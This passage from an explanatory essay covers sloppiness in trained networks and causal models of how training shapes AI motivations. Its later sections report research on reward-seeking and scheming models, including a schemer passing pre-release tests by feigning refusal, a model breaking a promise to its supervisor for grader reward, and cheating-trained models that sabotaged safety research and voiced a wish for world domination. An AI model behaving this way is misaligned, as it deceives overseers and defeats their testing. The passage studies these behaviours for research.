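### Eigenvalues in a trained network

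For a network that assigns probabilities to answers, each entry of the Fisher information matrix is the average product of the log probability's derivatives with respect to two weights. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated the matrix's eigenvalues for ResNet-20, the image network from the copy-and-perturb experiments. Their version had about 270,000 weights and classified all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly. The full matrix would have more than 70 billion entries, so they approximated it from 1,500 images and checked that the eigenvalues stabilised as they added more images.

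A few eigenvalues were large, about as many as the ten image classes. The rest formed a long tail, spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale across thousands of combinations of weights. The cell models showed the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

The pattern emerged during training, as the number of moderate eigenvalues fell. When Bauer and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, the network still learned every label, but the number of moderate and large eigenvalues rose instead. The network's design was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what it had to learn.

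### Many networks, one set of predictions

The eigenvalues describe the region around one network. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared whole training runs in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2,296 configurations, which differed in design, size, training method, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, image distortions and seed. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

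They compared the models by their predictions alone. If two models give probabilities p(c) and q(c) to class c, the distance between them for one image is

−log Σ_c √(p(c) · q(c)),

which is zero when the probabilities match. Averaging over 50,000 training images gives the distance between the models. With ten classes, the predictions have 450,000 dimensions. Mao and colleagues then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved the distances. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure by their measure, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. For new images the figures were 63% and 95%.

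The runs started near the same point, where the network gives every class an equal probability, and most ended near the correct answers. In between they followed similar routes, probably because all the networks learned the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. Network design affected the route most, followed by training method. A large network followed nearly the same route as a small one of similar design but got further in the same number of steps. About 1,500 of the saved models, from 370 runs, lay away from the main set and were wrong 90% of the time, but more than half of those runs later reached zero training error.

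In the cell models, the set of predictions is thin because the equations can produce little else. This explanation fails for neural networks, which can learn even random labels. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, attribute the thinness to the task instead. They solved the case of linear models, whose training runs on CIFAR-10 look similar to those of deep networks when plotted the same way. In these models, as with the bowl-shaped loss, each training step multiplies the error along any direction in the data by 1 − ηλ, where the eigenvalue λ measures how much the data vary along that direction.

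Real images, text and sounds have eigenvalues that fall off steeply. Suppose the first eigenvalue is 1, each eigenvalue after it is the previous one divided by e, and the learning rate η is 0.5. After 100 steps, the error along the first direction has vanished, but 40% remains along the fifth and more than 99% along the tenth, so the predictions have moved in only a few directions. Mao and colleagues also worked out that the set of predictions gains dimensions if the eigenvalues fall off slowly or if the initial weights are large compared with those the task requires, and that longer training often adds dimensions too.

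The proofs cover linear models and some close relatives, and apply to deep networks only by analogy. Bauer and colleagues' experiment with shuffled labels provides independent support, since changing the task changed the eigenvalues.

### Runs that diverge in their weights

These results are compatible with the finding that changing one weight at the start can lead a training run to different weights, because Mao and colleagues mapped predictions, not weights. When they applied a standard search for shared dimensions to the weights of networks with different seeds, they found none. The share of the variation that a few dimensions could explain fell in proportion to the number of seeds.

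Both results can hold because very different weights can give nearly the same predictions. Some changes to the weights, such as swapping two hidden units, make no difference. Large changes along sloppy combinations of weights alter the predictions only slightly, so two training runs can drift far apart in these directions and still agree on most images.

The networks may still disagree on some questions, and the distance between two models, like average accuracy, can hide a rare difference. Suppose two networks agree except on one question in 10,000, where one assigns 99% probability to a safe dose and the other assigns 99% to a dangerous one. The distance between them is about 0.00016. An untrained network with ten possible answers is about 1.15 from the correct ones, or 7,000 times as far. A map that captures 98% of the structure could easily miss the difference between these two networks.

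All of Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also learned from the same images. Their maps show that predictions are fairly insensitive to training settings, which is useful to a developer choosing a learning rate. The maps do not show what would happen if the company with the medical assistant left out its forum posts, because changing the data changes the task, and the task seems to determine the route.

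### Where the comparison with training breaks down

Biologists' main difficulty is that they know which reactions occur but not how fast. Sloppiness means that they often don't need to know the speeds. A developer knows every parameter value but has no shortcut for working out the effect of a change, and learning that most combinations of weights hardly matter doesn't provide one.

Biologists also depend on simulations that take little computing power. Brown and colleagues ran their equations for more than 15,000 sets of rate constants. If a training run takes two months, 15,000 runs done one after another would take 2,500 years.

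Another advantage of the cell model is that its variables are proteins, which a laboratory can measure and a drug can block, so "block PI3K" is already an intervention in the model. Biologists spent decades finding those proteins before anyone wrote down the equations. Training code has no ready-made variable for whether the trained model gives good advice on insulin.

Stiff combinations do not fill this gap reliably. In the growth-factor model, the stiffest one was roughly the ratio of the rates that switch Ras and Raf off to the rates that switch them on. Brown and colleagues could interpret it, and mutations in those two proteins are known to cause cancer. But most of the combinations in the 17 models mixed many parameters, and Gutenkunst and colleagues note that experimenters can only act on the original parameters. Bauer and colleagues make a similar point about sloppy combinations.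 The genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can vary together with little harm, but the fly may still need each of them. In a neural network, a stiff combination spreads over a vast number of weights. A developer could change it by editing the finished network, but not by choosing a learning rate or the share of journal articles in the training data.

A closer parallel would treat the training data as the parameters. Metagradients let a developer build this kind of matrix, with each document's data weight as a parameter and the answer to each test question as a prediction. For a million documents and 500 questions, at most 500 of its eigenvalues are nonzero, so almost all independent combinations of data weights have no first-order effect on the answers, but only because there are so few questions. It would be more informative if a handful of the 500 dominated, since a few backward passes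 might then be enough to reconstruct the effects on all the questions. Chen and colleagues' low scores with 50 passes suggest that the effects are not so concentrated, although a better reconstruction method could change that conclusion.

Finally, the matrix describes only small changes. Suppose the two decay rates move from 1 and 1.2 to 1.3 and 0.8. This move is five times as long as those in the table and almost exactly in the sloppy direction. The derivatives predict that the total at time 2 will fall by 0.009, but it rises by 0.050. Brown and colleagues could guard against such errors because they ran the full model for every set of constants in their sample. The corresponding check for training is to retrain, and the result can be just as surprising. It was when Lee and colleagues removed the worked examples from their arithmetic data.

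## Causal models built from experiments and selection arguments

Developers who can't calculate the effect of a training change from the code can instead reason about which behaviours training rewards, using a causal graph with far fewer variables than the code has. They can also treat each training run as one trial, vary its ingredients and measure average effects, as medical researchers do with a drug.

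### From reward to lasting influence

The behavioral selection model, which appeared in December 2025, is a way of predicting AI motivations. The main fact it uses from the training code is that reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to reward. Its variables are cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a network that affect the network's actions. A pattern is influential if removing it would substantially change those actions in many situations.

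The model's proponents explain it with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. The causal graph has these links:

1. A cognitive pattern makes certain actions more likely, such as writing a particular line of code.
2. The actions determine how many tests the program passes and what score the reward model gives.
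3. These two results add up to the reward.
4. The update rule strengthens the computations behind well-rewarded actions, so the pattern gains influence.
5. If the pattern still has influence when the company releases the agent, it affects what the agent does in the world, with long-run consequences such as gaining money or power.

To predict whether a pattern will spread, a developer works out which actions it favours and traces their effects through the graph. Suppose a pattern favours whatever raises the reward figure in the log files. If the agent edits the log without changing the reward that training uses, the pattern gains nothing. But if the agent can raise the logged figure only by passing tests, which also raises the real reward, the pattern gains as much as one that favours passing tests.

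Proponents call a pattern a motivation if it favours whichever actions the network predicts will bring about a certain result. They use the word to describe behaviour, without claiming that the network contains anything like a human desire.

### Different motivations, identical training

The coding agent could earn the highest possible reward with any of several motivations. It might seek reward itself. It might seek reward as a means to something that comes only after release, such as long-term power, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a set of narrow habits, such as satisfying tests and flattering the reward model, that together earn the same reward. If the agent is competent, all three lead to the same actions in training, so nobody could tell which one it has from a complete record of its actions and rewards.

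An agent with the motivation the developer wants may receive slightly less reward. If some tests are faulty, an agent that writes what the user asked for will fail them, while one that writes whatever passes will not.

The outcome can then depend heavily on where training starts. Suppose each round multiplies a pattern's influence by the average reward it earns. Two patterns that both earn 1.00 keep their original ratio of influence however long training lasts. But suppose an honest pattern earns 0.95 and starts with a thousand times the influence of a reward-seeking pattern that earns 1.00. The reward-seeking pattern needs about 135 rounds to catch up. If training stops after 50, the honest pattern still has about 77 times as much influence.

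The model therefore needs assumptions about which patterns are common or easy to learn at the start, and the arguments for these assumptions conflict. Pretraining on human text favours patterns that produce familiar behaviour. One general motivation may take fewer weights to represent than many habits, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Habits need less reasoning before each action, which favours the patchwork. Some people also argue that scheming is likely because so many long-term goals would lead to it, but critics reply that counting possible goals is uninformative without knowing how likely training is to produce each.

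The order of events matters too. Training can't reward a cheat that the agent never tries, and a few early penalties may stop it from trying a subtler version that would have earned a reward. Proponents accept that their graph won't help much if each update depends heavily on the patterns already present.

Testing before release also affects which models are deployed. Developers can offer a model a reward for doing something harmful and discard the model if it accepts. This would expose a simple reward-seeker, but a capable schemer might refuse in order to be released.

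One of the proponents later clarified that motivations matter because they predict what happens when circumstances change, even if training behaviour was identical. He also agreed with an objection that the original account had largely left out reflection. An AI might reason about its own aims and revise them, and he thought this could be the main cause of its motivations. In the basic graph, a pattern can gain influence only through reward, but released AIs that share memories or messages might also pass aims to one another, much as people pass on a culture.

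### Changing what a model expects to be rewarded

An experiment can separate some of these motivations by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. In Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks.

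The researchers tested saved versions of a model from a reinforcement learning run in OpenAI's o3 line. The run included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
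| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. On harmless choices of coding style, the gap also tended to grow during training when the grader was one of the two conflicting authorities. It changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as the user and the company's leaders, so the model had not simply become more obedient to anyone the documents described.

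The method also produced sensible results for models with a known history. The average gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 33 in the original. But the method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from a schemer that seeks it for a later purpose, since Apollo Research counts both as reward-seeking.

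Of the three conditions for tractability, the behavioral selection model does well on computation, because following a graph doesn't require a training run. A developer can also set the rewards and, with Apollo's method, measure part of the motivation. The model is weak on accuracy over a stated range because it gives no numbers for starting influence. A developer can therefore use it to identify motivations that training would favour, but can rarely tell from it which one to expect.

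"Reward-seeking" would be the wrong variable if it behaved like total cholesterol, for example if two training methods produced the same gap in Apollo's tests but only one of the resulting models cheated after release.

### Characters as variables

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses different variables, the characters or personas that a network learns to imitate. To predict the next word of a novel or a forum thread, a network has to model the people in it, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many characters. Companies then train the network on conversations between a user and an assistant, a stage called post-training. In this account, post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

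The causal model takes the order of the training stages and the kinds of text in each from the training setup, and adds the characters. For each training example, we ask what sort of person would give this answer to this request, and predict that training will make the Assistant more like that person.

This helps explain why networks that other researchers trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely to be malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect, because a helpful person might also write it when asked. Researchers call this change to the requests inoculation prompting.

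The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, which updates the odds between two hypotheses by comparing how well each predicts the evidence. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is 100 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code unasked. One example of such code changes the odds to 1 to 10, and a second changes them to 10 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters are equally likely to provide it, the odds don't change. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that training follows Bayes' rule this closely.

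A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and adding it to that activity strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors taken from early in pretraining still changed the behaviour of the post-trained model. This fits the idea that post-training adjusts existing characters, though it doesn't rule out other changes.

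Marks and colleagues describe a result that fits less neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model usually prefers and a harmful one. When the model continued the user's own text, the coin landed on the side for the preferred task in 88% of continuations and on the other side in 1%. Over many such messages, the version before post-training gave each side about half the time. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including traits leaking between characters and the network itself acquiring preferences.

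### A training change that separates the two models

Both models can explain why inoculation prompting works, so its success does not distinguish between them, even though the method changes the requests and keeps the outputs the same. In the behavioral selection model, when the request is for the cheat, a pattern of following instructions earns full reward, so rewarding the cheat no longer favours other patterns over it.

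A better test is to reward many kinds of real cheating without asking for any of it. Suppose the company with the medical assistant uses an automatic check that accepts any answer with a reference, and the assistant learns to invent references. On a simple reading of the persona selection model, the Assistant becomes a dishonest character and will also mislead patients when no check is involved. Under the behavioral selection model, the assistant could instead do whatever the check rewards and otherwise stay the same.

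Experiments have produced both results. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, reports that after Claude was trained to cheat on coding tasks, it sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic later trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on many varied, real cheats. According to the company's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in a discussion of *RL creates split personas* (Betley, 2026), this model did harmful and deceptive things when it believed they would earn reward. When nothing suggested reward or grading, it appeared aligned and showed no sign of the broad malice seen in the earlier experiment.

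The later result favours the behavioral selection model, but the two experiments differed in more than one way, so they don't show which difference mattered. *RL creates split personas* offers a way to reconcile the results. Reinforcement learning may teach a network to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each setting, so that a reckless one handles complex coding tasks and the usual one answers ordinary questions. Betley says this framing is unproven.

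It also reveals a weakness in the persona selection model. If researchers can add a new character for every setting, they can explain any result after the fact. A fair test would require them to name the character before training and predict how it would behave on new tasks. Personas would be the wrong variables if training sets that people judged to imply the same character regularly produced different behaviour, or if equal shifts along a persona vector had different effects depending on what caused them.

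On the three conditions, this model also needs little computation, and developers can change the relevant text and measure some traits. Its weakness is its range, because Marks and colleagues limit their claims to assistants roughly like today's. They think much heavier post-training might make the model less useful, although they did not notice this happening as post-training grew in 2025.

### Crossing base models with training data

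Experiments can measure the effects of training choices without any theory of motives or characters. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigates where language models get their cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that they share with people. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. For most of the biases, each test has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, scaled from −1 to 1, and is positive when the model makes the usual human error.

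Two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, normally receive different instruction data, which are examples of requests and good answers. OLMo's set is Tulu-2, and T5's is Flan. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each set, with three random seeds per combination, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases. The average scores for two biases show how the design works. One is judging valid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable, and the other is giving too much weight to negative information.

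| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Negativity bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | 0.28 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Switching the base model from OLMo to T5 raises belief bias by about 0.31, averaged over both sets of instruction data. Switching the instruction data from Tulu-2 to Flan changes it by less than 0.01, averaged over both base models. For negativity bias, the instruction data has a larger effect than the base model, with a change of 0.38 compared with 0.09.

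Based on the variation between seeds, the belief bias effect of 0.31 has a typical error of about 0.04, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The negativity effect of 0.38 has a typical error of about 0.18 because single runs varied so much. For example, the three seeds with OLMo and Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. Among 32 biases, one or two effects about twice their typical error could easily appear by chance.

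To compare the overall patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point and measured how well the points formed groups. On their main measure, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. The results support ranking pretraining above instruction data, but 0.104 is still a weak grouping, and the researchers don't report what share of the biases pretraining caused.

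"Pretraining" is also an ambiguous intervention here, because swapping OLMo for T5 changes the model's size and internal design as well as the text it learned from. The same grouping appeared in six publicly available models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike. This makes internal design a less likely explanation, although different teams had trained those six models with different methods. Pretraining one design on two sets of text would be a better test. If the biases then no longer grouped by base model, pretraining data would be the wrong variable. Itzhak and colleagues ruled out pretraining new models as too expensive.

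### Average effects as the target

Crossed experiments measure a choice's average effect over seeds by comparing runs with and without it. Researchers can estimate this effect without following any training steps, as long as nothing else differs systematically between the two groups of runs. In a crossed design, every setting of one choice appears equally often with every setting of the others. When there are too many choices for that, researchers can assign the settings at random, so that the other differences tend to cancel out.

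Each run also provides evidence about every choice. Testing the company's ten yes-or-no choices one at a time needed 2,200 runs. In a balanced design, where each choice takes each value in half the runs, the typical error in an estimated effect is 2/√N points for N runs, so 400 runs estimate all ten effects with the same precision.

Those effects are averages over the settings of the other choices, which can be misleading. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding training text meant to give a model a desirable persona. When such text was present from the start of pretraining, adding more in a later stage lowered a score for misaligned answers from 67.1% to 56.9%. Without the early text, the later text had little effect. The average effect of the later text in a crossed experiment would be about five points, which is wrong in both cases. Researchers need to report the effect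 separately with and without the early text.

The apparent effect of pretraining text similarly depends on when researchers measure it. At the end of pretraining, models with and without the early text scored 52.1% and 49.3% on a test of desired values, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training.

Crossed experiments do best on two of the three conditions. Their variables are choices a developer makes, and their results are reliable for the settings tested, given enough seeds. They do worst on computation, because every data point requires a training run. Itzhak and colleagues reduced the computation by fine-tuning existing models and adjusting only a small set of added weights, but each run still took five to ten days on four processors. If the company measures effects in small models instead, it can check them by predicting the results of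 a few large runs before doing them. If a choice helps small models but harms large ones, even a precise measurement of its average effect in small models will be misleading.
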